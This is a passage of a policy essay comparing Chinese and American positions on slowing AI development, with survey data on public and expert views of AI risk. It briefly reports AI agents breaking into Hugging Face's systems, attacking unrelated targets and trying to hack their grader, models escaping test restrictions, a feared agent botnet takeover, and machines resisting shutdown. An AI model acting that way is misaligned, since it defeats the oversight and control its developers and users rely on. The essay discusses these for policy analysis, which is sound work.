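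This evidence supports the claim that the most capable models in September 2026 were the most dangerous, and that they were American. It does not show that they were dangerous because they were closed. Companies that run a model on their own computers can watch for abuse and cut off the user. Martin reports, for example, that Anthropic found a Chinese-speaking group, including two students in Hunan, using Claude to look for unknown flaws in security software. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it unobserved. Openness lets outsiders study a model and repair some of its faults, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are published.

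Hu called it nonsense to say that Chinese open models carry a greater risk of loss of control, but he gave no technical reason. He also said Chinese models are at most three to six months behind. If that is right, people will soon be able to download models with abilities like those Chen Yixin fears in Mythos. Chen also listed the open-source agent OpenClaw, known in China as "the lobster", among the dangers, because attackers can take over the devices it manages. Hu said nearly everyone he knows who uses it keeps it on a separate computer.

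### Poorer countries and nearer harms

The appeal to poorer countries is partly an argument about fairness. Rich countries have already gained from AI, and a halt now would keep poorer countries behind. Chen Yixin called AI an "international public good" that should help the Global South close an "intelligence gap". China's representative in Geneva, Jia Guide, made a similar case at the United Nations dialogue in July.

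However, a clinic that wants help reading scans needs electricity, trained staff and a cheap, reliable model, not superintelligence. A limit on the most advanced training runs would leave existing models in use, and by summer 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 were close to the American frontier and free to download, according to a JPMorgan analysis that Qi quotes. The argument is stronger against rules that would ban open models or that small developers could not afford to follow. Poorer countries would also suffer from a loss of control over AI that they had done nothing to cause, so they too have some reason to favour slowing down.

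Good evidence supports the argument for dealing with nearer harms first. Faked videos and automated hacking already exist, and a government with limited staff has to set priorities. But milder forms of loss of control, though less familiar, were as current as any harm on Chen's list, because models had already broken out of test environments by September 2026.

A slower pace would also help with several of Chen's own worries. He complained that rapid progress keeps leaving laws, ethical principles and institutions behind, and banks and power companies need time to repair flaws before attackers find them. His remedy, as in the *Qiushi* article, is faster and better governance rather than slower development.

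### What the heads of Chinese AI companies say

Chinese companies would bear much of the burden of a slowdown. Their leaders made their best-known remarks on advanced AI before the incidents of summer 2026, and some may have changed their minds since.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. He thought it might take two, five or ten years but would arrive within our lifetimes. He also said that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. His view of the embargo helps explain why the containment argument appeals to Chinese engineers as well as to editorial writers.

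Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, defended continuing to develop AI despite the danger. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, he described asking his company's chatbot, Kimi, whether developers should go on if AGI or superintelligence might threaten humanity. Yang endorsed the chatbot's answer that they should, because stopping would mean giving up a higher limit for human civilisation.

At the same conference, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that AI had already begun to improve itself, citing coding tools that wrote most of their own code. He expected the change to be gradual. He does not run Tencent, so his remarks are better evidence of what its researchers think than of company policy.

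Zhang Peng of Zhipu, who signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, told reporters in autumn 2025 that AI might surpass people in some respects by 2030 but would still be well behind in many others. In a speech that September, Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI only the starting point and said the final goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself.

Most of these company heads treat superintelligence as a distant prospect or a goal, and only Zhang has publicly treated it as a reason for delay. Some observers suggest that Chinese company heads take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. That fits Liang, who talked about AGI in his interview, but not Wu, who made superintelligence his stated aim, or Yang, who raised its dangers himself. Zhang doubts that it will come soon but took it seriously enough to sign. The observers' view is also hard to hold consistently,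 since anyone who expects AGI and expects AI to improve AI needs a reason to think that progress will stop at the human level.

### Chinese replies in favour of cooperation

Several of the scholars whom Global Times quoted against Amodei also argued against an AI race. Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, told Chen Qingrui that American politicians were so worried about China that they were neglecting safety and long-term risks. He said a winner-takes-all approach would make common rules harder to build and leave the major powers without basic safeguards. His opposition to any governance that locks in an existing lead still leaves room for other rules.

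Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade institute, said that no country could handle the challenges of AI alone. Xiang, who had called Amodei hostile, also wanted the major AI powers to reach a consensus on safety. None of the three proposed limiting the pace of AI development, and a state newspaper was unlikely to publish such a proposal that week. But their objection to the race also applies to China, though they did not say so.

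Zeng Yi's remark of January 2026 that developers should "slow down a bit" is a more direct reply, because he made it in *People's Daily* and without mentioning American interests. His reasons would apply equally if the leading laboratories were Chinese. Xue Lan's warning against AI that improves itself without engineers also applies to both countries.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told the Guardian that there was "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government, because TC260's new framework also covers self-improving AI. Su thought that China's central authority over infrastructure and business might help it respond to an AI disaster better than the United States could. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment was less confident and said that neither government appeared ready for a real loss of control.

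## How American and other Western positions compare

Americans disagree with each other about AI risk at least as sharply as they disagree with Beijing. In September 2026, two legislators proposed prison terms for people who build superintelligence, the heads of three leading AI companies asked for a slower pace, and President Trump dismissed the fears as exaggerated. A year earlier, several Western scientists had asked for a conditional ban.

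### Scientists who would stop before superintelligence

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the same Statement on Superintelligence as Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi. Hinton told the BBC in December 2024 that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within 30 years. This is a personal judgement, since nobody has a reliable method for calculating such a figure.

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot reach its goal once it is off. He proposes building machines that are unsure what people want and therefore have a reason to accept correction.

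In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop what he calls "Scientist AI", which would make predictions and explain them but have no goals of its own. Zeng, by contrast, would give AI a sense of self and teach it to care about people. Both men think nobody should build superintelligence yet, but they might disagree about when it would be safe to do so.

MIRI's leaders are more pessimistic. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they mean the title literally for any superintelligence built with present methods, whichever country builds it. On this view, a halt that left out China would fail, which helps explain why MIRI collects Chinese statements in favour of cooperation.

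### The pacing proposal

Anthropic said earlier in 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or briefly pause frontier development, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. By 12 September, its chief executive wanted companies to actually slow down.

Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had advanced much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems had worked as a group, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

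His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, to check how it trains its models and report incidents, much as bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, whatever its competitors did.

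Under this plan, training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make their models safe. Amodei thinks the pause requested in the 2023 letter made little sense, because models then were too weak to deceive people or act on their own and researchers could have learned little from studying them. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

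Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised outside evaluators similar access, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", though he is not purely a rival, since Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres.

Critics asked why these executives should set the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei had conceded part of this in January, when he ranked AI companies as the next danger after authoritarian governments, in a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The companies could also slow down on their own, but Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*,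 explain that competition, the pursuit of profit and Trump's opposition discourage this, so the proposals depend on everyone acting together.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also asked for laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing in general. It called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

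Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, while the scientists would not let anyone build superintelligence until there was broad agreement that it would be safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it. The complaint is serious because Amodei's case for continuing depends on that optimism.

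### The Trump administration: stay ahead of China

The White House called its 2025 plan for AI "Winning the Race". Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* describes it as a strategy to maintain America's advantage and welcomes its support for safety testing. The administration has continued to put that advantage ahead of safety. When the company heads asked for a slower pace, Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

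On 29 September Trump gathered the heads of the AI companies at the White House for a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", his name for AI in general. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

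Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that under the accord, the companies agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by their boards, and that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding. Amodei thinks the accord encourages steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The administration evidently accepts that models can go wrong, but not that companies should therefore build them more slowly.

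The Trump administration's position on China is less clear. Trump and Xi had agreed in September on a channel for AI incidents, but by 2 October Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The two positions are compatible if the channel is only for warning the other side after an accident, since that would require no joint research and no limit on either country's models.

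### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders asked in May for a treaty banning superintelligence, and for leading scientists to be free to share technical information and draw up red lines. He cited the American and Chinese scientists he had gathered at the Capitol, including Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, according to his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. On 3 September, he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill, making Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

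Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and begun to review models. The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek agreements with other countries and use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence from being developed anywhere.

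The ban in the Statement on Superintelligence would end if scientists and the public were satisfied, but the bill's ban has no such condition. The bill also defines superintelligence more broadly, so that it includes AGI. Its definition covers AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so.

On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If he was right, the bill's ban might cover a product that people were already using. Zeng, who welcomes AGI, wants much less restriction.

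Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Several employees of the leading companies still endorsed it. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

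### The argument that China would not slow down

The commonest American objection to all these proposals is that restraint is pointless because China would carry on. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, puts the conclusion in his title. The argument needs four premises:

- **Intentions:** China would keep developing the most advanced AI whatever the United States did, and would refuse or break a joint agreement.
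- **Catching up:** Chinese developers could close the gap and pull ahead while American companies held back.
- **Checking:** neither country could verify an agreement well enough to rely on it.
- **Stakes:** a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger of racing.

The premise about intentions is largely a claim about how Chinese leaders see AI risk, because leaders who thought an uncontrollable AI would threaten them too would have a reason to accept limits. The premise about stakes also includes a claim about Chinese views. Amodei wrote that projects linked to the Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*), which assumes that Chinese developers care less about those risks. The premises about catching up and checking are mostly about chips, engineering and inspection.

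People who reject the argument about China's intentions cite what Chinese officials have said. MIRI's collection includes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning at Davos in January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, said that people must keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. These statements are good evidence that Chinese leaders see a danger and want talks, but none of the three is an offer to slow down. In September 2026 the foreign ministry dismissed the American appeals as fearmongering.

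Supporters of an agreement can also point to Chinese regulation. Companies must register a model before its public launch, which shows that Beijing is able and willing to delay its own industry for a purpose it cares about. So far that purpose has mainly been political control. As far as is publicly known, China has not yet held back a model over the risk that humans might lose control of it.

The premise also combines two predictions: that China would continue if the United States stopped alone, and that it would refuse a joint limit. China probably would continue alone, since Xi wants rapid development and several Chinese company heads want AGI. Whether it would refuse a joint limit is much less certain, because the Trump administration opposes a slowdown and has not offered such a limit. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China would reject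 any deal that left it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. If they are right, American terms matter as much as Chinese attitudes, and Amodei's plan to keep the lead is an obstacle to a deal.

The argument about China catching up is stronger. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid making it easier for the Party to catch up. But the lead in chips has not produced a long lead in models. Amodei wants a year or two of extra time, but would let democracies slow down only as far as their lead allows. If Hu Xijin's estimate of the gap is roughly right, democracies acting alone could gain half a year at most.

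The rest of the time would have to come from chip controls or from an agreement with China. Amodei hopes the controls will widen the lead over three to five years, but the swarm he fears could arrive in six to twelve months. By his own figures, coordination with China is more urgent than its place as the third step suggests.

China's pace may also depend on America's. *America First*, an online essay, suggests that slowing American laboratories would probably slow open models elsewhere too, though it calls this speculation. Chinese companies that learn from American models would have less to learn from. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* warns against treating China as only a follower, because the Party has often moved large amounts of money quickly once it saw a strategic opportunity. The Chinese government might therefore start to pursue AGI more urgently,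 even if it seems relaxed about it today.

In a passage reproduced in *Akash's Shortform*, an AI developer says it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. It says a verifiable slowdown or pause is difficult because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, their equipment has many other uses, and a country that secretly continued could take the lead.

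Verification is a problem for research as well as diplomacy. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, similarly called for the two governments to discuss pacing in September. The premise is partly true for now, since nobody has shown that verification methods would work between rivals. But it supports developing those methods, which the employees' letter of July 2026 had requested, at least as much as it supports racing.

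How strict inspections must be also depends on what the two governments believe about the race. If both believe the winner will rule the world, each will be strongly tempted to cheat, and inspections must be nearly perfect. Weaker inspections might be enough if both believe the winner might lose control of its own AI, because cheating would then be less attractive.

Many Americans in government think that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces part of the Biden administration's chip policy to the same belief. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but he asks what the two countries are racing for, since a better model does not build drones and a country also needs factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers.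 He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those unimportant. He adds that a huge American lead might tempt Beijing to act, for instance against Taiwan, before that lead became permanent.

Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, objects that Amodei offers no evidence for his view of how Chinese people see alignment. He also disputes that American companies are "carefully preventing" the risks, given how often their models have misbehaved. Both objections are fair, though Amodei was writing about Chinese AI projects, not Chinese scientists. Only one head of a leading Chinese developer, Zhang Peng, has signed a call for a ban, and a Chinese model escaped its test restrictions in August 2026. American developers have much the same record of signing such calls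 and containing their models.

The argument works well against a long slowdown by the United States alone, but neither Amodei nor Sanders proposes that as a complete solution. The case against a joint slowdown relies on an untested guess about Chinese intentions and on the difficulty of verification, a problem few people have tried to solve.

### Five questions compared

| Group | How likely is extreme harm? | How soon? | From what cause? | What remedy? | Who should act? |
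|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese scientists | Zeng: a risk of extinction "will be present" (July 2023) | Huang: AGI by about 2045 (2024). Yao: sooner than people had expected (July 2025) | Zeng: goals that differ from ours (Jan 2026). Zhang Ya-Qin: people misusing AI (April 2026) | Yao, Zeng, Zhang: conditional ban (Oct 2025). Xue: no self-improvement without engineers (July 2026) | Governments together (Sept 2025) |
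| Western scientists | Hinton: 10 to 20 per cent within 30 years (Dec 2024) | Hinton: possibly within 30 years (Dec 2024) | Russell: machines with fixed goals (2019). Bengio, Russell: people misusing AI (April 2026) | Bengio, Hinton, Russell: conditional ban (Oct 2025) | Governments together, in MIRI's view (2026) |
| Chinese government | *Qiushi*: AI could threaten human survival (Nov 2026) | TC260: early signs in current models (Sept 2026) | TC260: loss of control. Chen Yixin: hostile forces, spies, hackers (both Sept 2026) | Xi: laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response (July 2026) | All countries, through the United Nations (July 2026) |
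| Trump administration | Trump: concerns are exaggerated (Sept 2026) | No clear statement | Bessent: a Chinese lead, as cited by Amodei (Sept 2026) | Stay ahead; voluntary audits (Sept 2026) | American companies (Sept 2026) |
| Sanders and Casar | No estimate | No date | Companies building machines they cannot control (Sept 2026) | Permanent ban, with a pause on other advanced AI (Sept 2026) | Congress and a new agency, then other countries (Sept 2026) |
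| Chinese companies | Yang Zhilin: raised a possible threat to humanity (Jan 2026) | Liang Wenfeng: AGI in two, five or ten years (July 2024) | Little on record | Yang: carry on (Jan 2026). Zhang Peng: conditional ban (Oct 2025) | Little on record |
| American companies | Amodei: "very small" with the right choices (Nov 2026) | Amodei: a dangerous swarm in 6 to 12 months (Sept 2026) | Amodei: self-improvement, misaligned agents, misuse (Sept 2026) | Amodei, Altman, Musk: slower pace (Sept 2026) | Companies, then democracies, then China too (Sept 2026) |

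The record does not allow a real comparison of how likely Chinese and American figures think these risks are. Hinton gives a number, but the best-known Chinese warnings do not include one, so it is unclear whether Zeng considers extinction more or less likely than Hinton does. Their predicted timelines are also hard to compare, because Huang and Liang predicted when AGI would arrive, while Amodei predicted when a particular kind of attack would be possible. Huang and Liang also spoke in 2024, before AI began to speed up its own development.

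Officials and scientists tend to emphasize different causes of risk. Officials in each country name the other country as a danger. Chen cites American hacking models and export controls, while Bessent cites a Chinese lead. The scientists in the table worry about what the technology might do, or what people anywhere might do with it. But TC260 and *Qiushi* also discuss machines that escape control, so in China scientists and officials differ in emphasis.

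The case that scientists are closer to each other than to their own governments is strongest on what to do about AI risk. Yao, Zeng, Bengio, Hinton and Russell all signed a call for a ban that neither Xi nor Trump accepts. This comparison is partly circular, because people who sign the same text are bound to agree with it. Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen would keep building AI, which puts them closer to Beijing's position, and closer to Amodei's than to Zeng's. The claim therefore holds for a group of prominent signatories, but there is not enough evidence to extend it to Chinese or Western scientists in general.

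Scientists and the government also disagree more in the United States than in China. Zeng and Chinese officials broadly agree that loss of control is a danger and that countries should deal with it together, but they disagree about whether to stop. Hinton and Bengio disagree with Trump about both the size of the danger and the remedy. Western signatories are closer to Beijing than to Washington on the value of common international rules, although the rules Beijing wants would do more to spread AI than to limit it.

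The evidence on companies is the thinnest. The heads of American companies publicly debated a slowdown in September 2026, after the summer's incidents, while most of the Chinese statements are older remarks from interviews and conferences. Chinese executives may also avoid openly disagreeing with a government that wants rapid development, so their silence on slowing down could reflect indifference, caution or private support for it.

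## What surveys show about Chinese and American perceptions of risk

Among the general public, Chinese respondents are far more likely than Americans to think that the benefits of AI outweigh its risks, but they are only a little less concerned about the risks themselves. The common claim that the Chinese worry less about AI is therefore only partly right. Chinese evidence on extinction risk comes mostly from students and volunteers. There is too little evidence on researchers to say confidently whether those in China worry less than those in the United States.

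### How the public weighs benefits and risks

The polling company Ipsos regularly asks people in about 30 countries whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In its January 2022 results, 78 per cent of Chinese respondents agreed, more than in any other country, compared with 35 per cent of Americans, according to Corvino and Li (2024) in *Survey*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a nine-point rise in the Chinese figure by 2025, which would put it at about 87 per cent. The report draws on a survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries that Ipsos ran between 21 March and 4 April 2025. Respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI, and fewer than half in either country said it made them nervous.

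The American answers are as unusual as the Chinese ones. In the 2026 survey of 32 countries, Americans were the most likely to expect AI to damage their national economy, according to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. Canadians, Australians and Britons were also more nervous and less excited than most. An explanation of the gap therefore has to account for pessimism in English-speaking countries as well as optimism in China.

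The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG ran a more detailed study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, 48,340 people in 47 countries responded online, just over 1,000 in each country. Each person answered questions about one randomly chosen kind of AI: chatbots and similar tools, medical AI, AI for hiring, or AI in general. The table combines the study's figures for China and the United States.

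| Respondents who... | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| think the benefits outweigh the risks | 69% | 35% |
| think the risks outweigh the benefits | 10% | 45% |
| are concerned about bad outcomes | 67% | 75% |
| have experienced or observed bad outcomes | 51% | 39% |
| have experienced or observed benefits | 82% | 61% |
| think AI regulation is necessary | 63% | 72% |
| think present safeguards are sufficient | 69% | 29% |

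Chinese and American respondents were 34 points apart on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, but only 8 points apart on concern. China's 67 per cent was the lowest level of concern among the 47 countries, so the common claim has some basis. But about two-thirds of Chinese respondents were concerned, and more Chinese than Americans said they had already seen AI do harm. Most Chinese respondents appear to recognise the problems and think AI is worth having anyway.

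The study is less useful for measuring views on extreme risk. The 13 bad outcomes on KPMG's list include hacking, false information, job loss and environmental damage, but not extinction or loss of control. Job loss was the top concern in China, or tied for the top. An American who expects AI to take her job and a Chinese engineer who expects it to double his output would give opposite answers about AI's benefits, even if neither had thought about superintelligence.

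Many people may have no settled opinion. In the 2019 World Risk Poll, 20 per cent of Chinese respondents answered "don't know" to the question about AI. *Artificial Challenged Intelligence*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, cites this figure to argue against sweeping claims about Chinese enthusiasm for AI.

### Extinction and a pause

Corvino and Li asked more directly about extreme risk. Between 18 and 20 April 2024, they surveyed 1,028 students, split almost equally between Tsinghua and Peking University, through online forums that only current students can use. They asked how worried the students were that "machines with AI could eventually pose a threat to the human race". About 17 per cent said they were worried, 64 per cent said they were not, and 19 per cent were neutral or unsure.

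Americans seemed much more worried. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,000 American adults, 17 per cent thought it "very likely" that AI would cause human extinction, and another 27 per cent "somewhat likely". Rethink Priorities, an American research group, got lower estimates when it asked about extinction within the next 10 or 50 years. Thinking a danger is likely is different from worrying about it, so neither poll's results are closely comparable with the Chinese figure.

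The comparison also sets some of China's best students against ordinary American adults, which matters because elite students and the general public can hold different views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives results from two American polls that asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed, but in 2024 only about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did.

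These two groups of Americans differ by about 30 points, slightly more than the gap between the 17 per cent of Chinese students who were worried and the 44 per cent of American adults who thought extinction at least somewhat likely. Some of the apparent national gap may therefore come from comparing elite students with the general public. Nobody can calculate how much, because the surveys differ in wording and date, but Harvard students are a fairer comparison for Tsinghua students than American voters are.

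Other answers in the student survey fit the stereotype even less. Students ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also ranked AI last in a nearly identical question. But when asked which risk of AI concerned them most, students chose extinction-level risk second most often, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

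The students worried more than American adults about AI's effects on their daily lives, a reversal of the usual pattern. About 31 per cent of the students were worried and 49 per cent were largely unworried, whereas 72 per cent of American adults had said they worried little or not at all.

Opinion on a pause differed more clearly. Corvino and Li asked about "pausing the development of large-scale AI systems for at least six months worldwide". About 35 per cent of the students supported this and 43 per cent opposed it. In American polls from 2023, between 51 and 61 per cent of adults supported a pause of some kind, and between 19 and 25 per cent opposed it. The Americans answered in the year of the pause letter. By April 2024, the students knew that no pause had happened and nothing terrible had followed, which may have made a pause look less necessary.

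Chinese opinion was more evenly split in the April 2023 poll by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, with 33 per cent for some kind of pause and 31 per cent against. But respondents to that poll could answer that a pause would not work, an option the students did not have, so the two results are hard to compare.

As in the 2023 poll, regulation was much more popular than a pause. About 85 per cent of the students wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI, and 61 per cent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. In the polls Corvino and Li cite, American support for regulation ranges from 55 to 82 per cent, depending largely on the wording of the question. The lowest figure comes from a question about a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

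### One person, two answers

An engineer in Hangzhou might think AI has a 90% chance of making life much better and a 10% chance of ending humanity. If Ipsos asked her whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, she would agree, since the translation tool on her phone works well. She would also tell a second pollster that advanced AI poses a risk to human existence, because a 10% chance of extinction is a very serious risk. If a third pollster asked whether extinction is likely, she would say no.

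Her answers are consistent, but one newspaper could call her an optimist and another a pessimist. Her estimate of the danger is also in the range given by Geoffrey Hinton, who is widely seen as worried about AI.

Zeng Yi, who later signed the calls for a pause and a ban, surveyed Chinese opinion on "strong AI" with a colleague between 18 May and 14 July 2021. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) uses the term to cover both AGI and superintelligence. Of 1,032 respondents, 77 per cent thought strong AI should be developed and 68 per cent thought it posed an existential risk to humans.

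These two groups must overlap. If 77 people in 100 want strong AI, 23 do not. Even if all 23 are among the 68 who see an existential risk, the other 45 who see that risk also want the technology. At least 45 per cent of the respondents therefore gave both answers, and the true share is probably higher. (The survey let people skip questions, so the minimum is approximate.)

The 2023 poll on the pause gives a similar result. About 86 per cent of respondents thought large AI models would be good for society and 33 per cent supported a pause, so at least 19 per cent held both views.

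A high optimism score therefore does not measure how many people fear extinction. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, most respondents to the older of the two surveys accepted that strong AI posed an existential risk. Half a year later, Ipsos found their country to be the most optimistic about AI.

It is harder to explain why 68 per cent of those respondents saw an existential risk in 2021 but only 17 per cent of the students were worried in 2024. Opinion may have changed, but the questions also differ. Zeng and Sun asked whether strong AI, if built, "poses existential risks", and a person could say yes without expecting strong AI until 2100. Corvino and Li asked about present worry and about AI in general. People who do not expect superintelligence have little reason to worry about it, and only half of the students thought AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, compared with 67 per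 cent of American adults who thought it at least moderately likely.

### What is known about researchers

Most respondents to Zeng and Sun's survey were not experts, though it is sometimes treated as a poll of Chinese AI experts. About 14 per cent were AI scholars and another 15 per cent worked in AI development, together roughly 300 people. The rest came from other sciences, the humanities and other jobs. Zeng's team spread the questionnaire partly through WeChat groups, so people already interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer.

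The most useful group consists of only 63 people, who hold honours such as fellowships from Chinese computing and AI societies. Among them, 79 per cent thought strong AI should be developed and 72 per cent thought it posed an existential risk. They feared it might lack trustworthy guarantees, develop self-awareness, compete with people for resources or attack people who did not share its ideology. Only about 5 per cent expected autonomous AI to reach human level by 2030.

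These figures suggest that fear of extinction extended beyond a few signatories, though 63 volunteers are too few to represent the profession. In the survey as a whole, people working in AI were somewhat less convinced of the existential risk than other respondents.

In the 2023 poll on a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, about 46 per cent of respondents who worked on large AI models opposed the pause. Just over 24 per cent of AI researchers supported it, compared with 27 per cent of all respondents. But 81 per cent of those working on large models wanted mandatory rules on ethics, safety and governance for every model that serves the public, as did 93 per cent of other AI researchers.

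American experts are also more optimistic than the American public. In 2024 the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Stanford HAI reports that 73 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a good effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23 per cent of the public. This 50-point difference is larger than any between China and the United States in the KPMG table. Comparing Chinese engineers with American voters therefore confuses differences of profession with differences of nationality.

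International surveys of researchers have sometimes found large regional differences. In the best-known early survey, conducted in 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would outperform humans at every task. Those who had taken their first degree in Asia gave it an even chance within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America gave it an even chance within 74 years. This does not fit the idea that the Chinese think advanced AI is far away. Progress since then has made the Asian forecast look much better, though the question was about timing rather than danger.

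Zeng and Sun concluded the opposite from their 2021 results, that Chinese respondents expected strong AI somewhat later than researchers elsewhere did. Their evidence is weak because their figure of 89 per cent counts everyone who chose any date up to and including "after 2120", even those who chose 2050, the most popular answer. The figure mainly shows that about one in ten gave no date. Corvino and Li later cited it as if around 90 per cent expected strong AI only after 2120.

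In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants familiar with Chinese AI research described widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion. A professor from China said that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, did not think one was possible, and that Chinese AI companies "just want to use AI to make some money". Alibaba's chief executive, however, has named a self-improving superintelligence as the company's final goal.

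Participants from Germany and Britain were similarly sceptical, and one PhD student contrasted this with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset". The divide may therefore be between Silicon Valley and most other places, with China on the same side as much of Europe. But the paper calls its international comparison speculative, and the professor was describing other people's opinions. Doubting that an intelligence explosion will happen is also different from believing that one would be safe, and someone who thinks it impossible today could become very worried after seeing signs of it.

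### Samples, translation and caution

Online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach younger, more urban and better-educated people. Stanford HAI warns of this problem in the KPMG study, and the Chinese sample does look unusual. In the study, 89 per cent of Chinese respondents said they deliberately used AI at least every few months, compared with 53 per cent of Americans. The Chinese figure is hard to believe for all adults in late 2024, including elderly farmers. The bias probably makes China look more optimistic than it is, because younger, richer and better-educated people trusted AI more across the study.

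KPMG's researchers say that the differences between countries remain after they adjust for age and education. This is somewhat reassuring, but the adjustment cannot show what people think if they are missing from the sample for other reasons, such as having no internet connection.

Even if three in ten Chinese adults had no chance of joining the panel, and none of them thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, the share of all Chinese adults who held that view would fall from 69 to 48 per cent, still well above the American 35 per cent. Sampling alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap in optimism.

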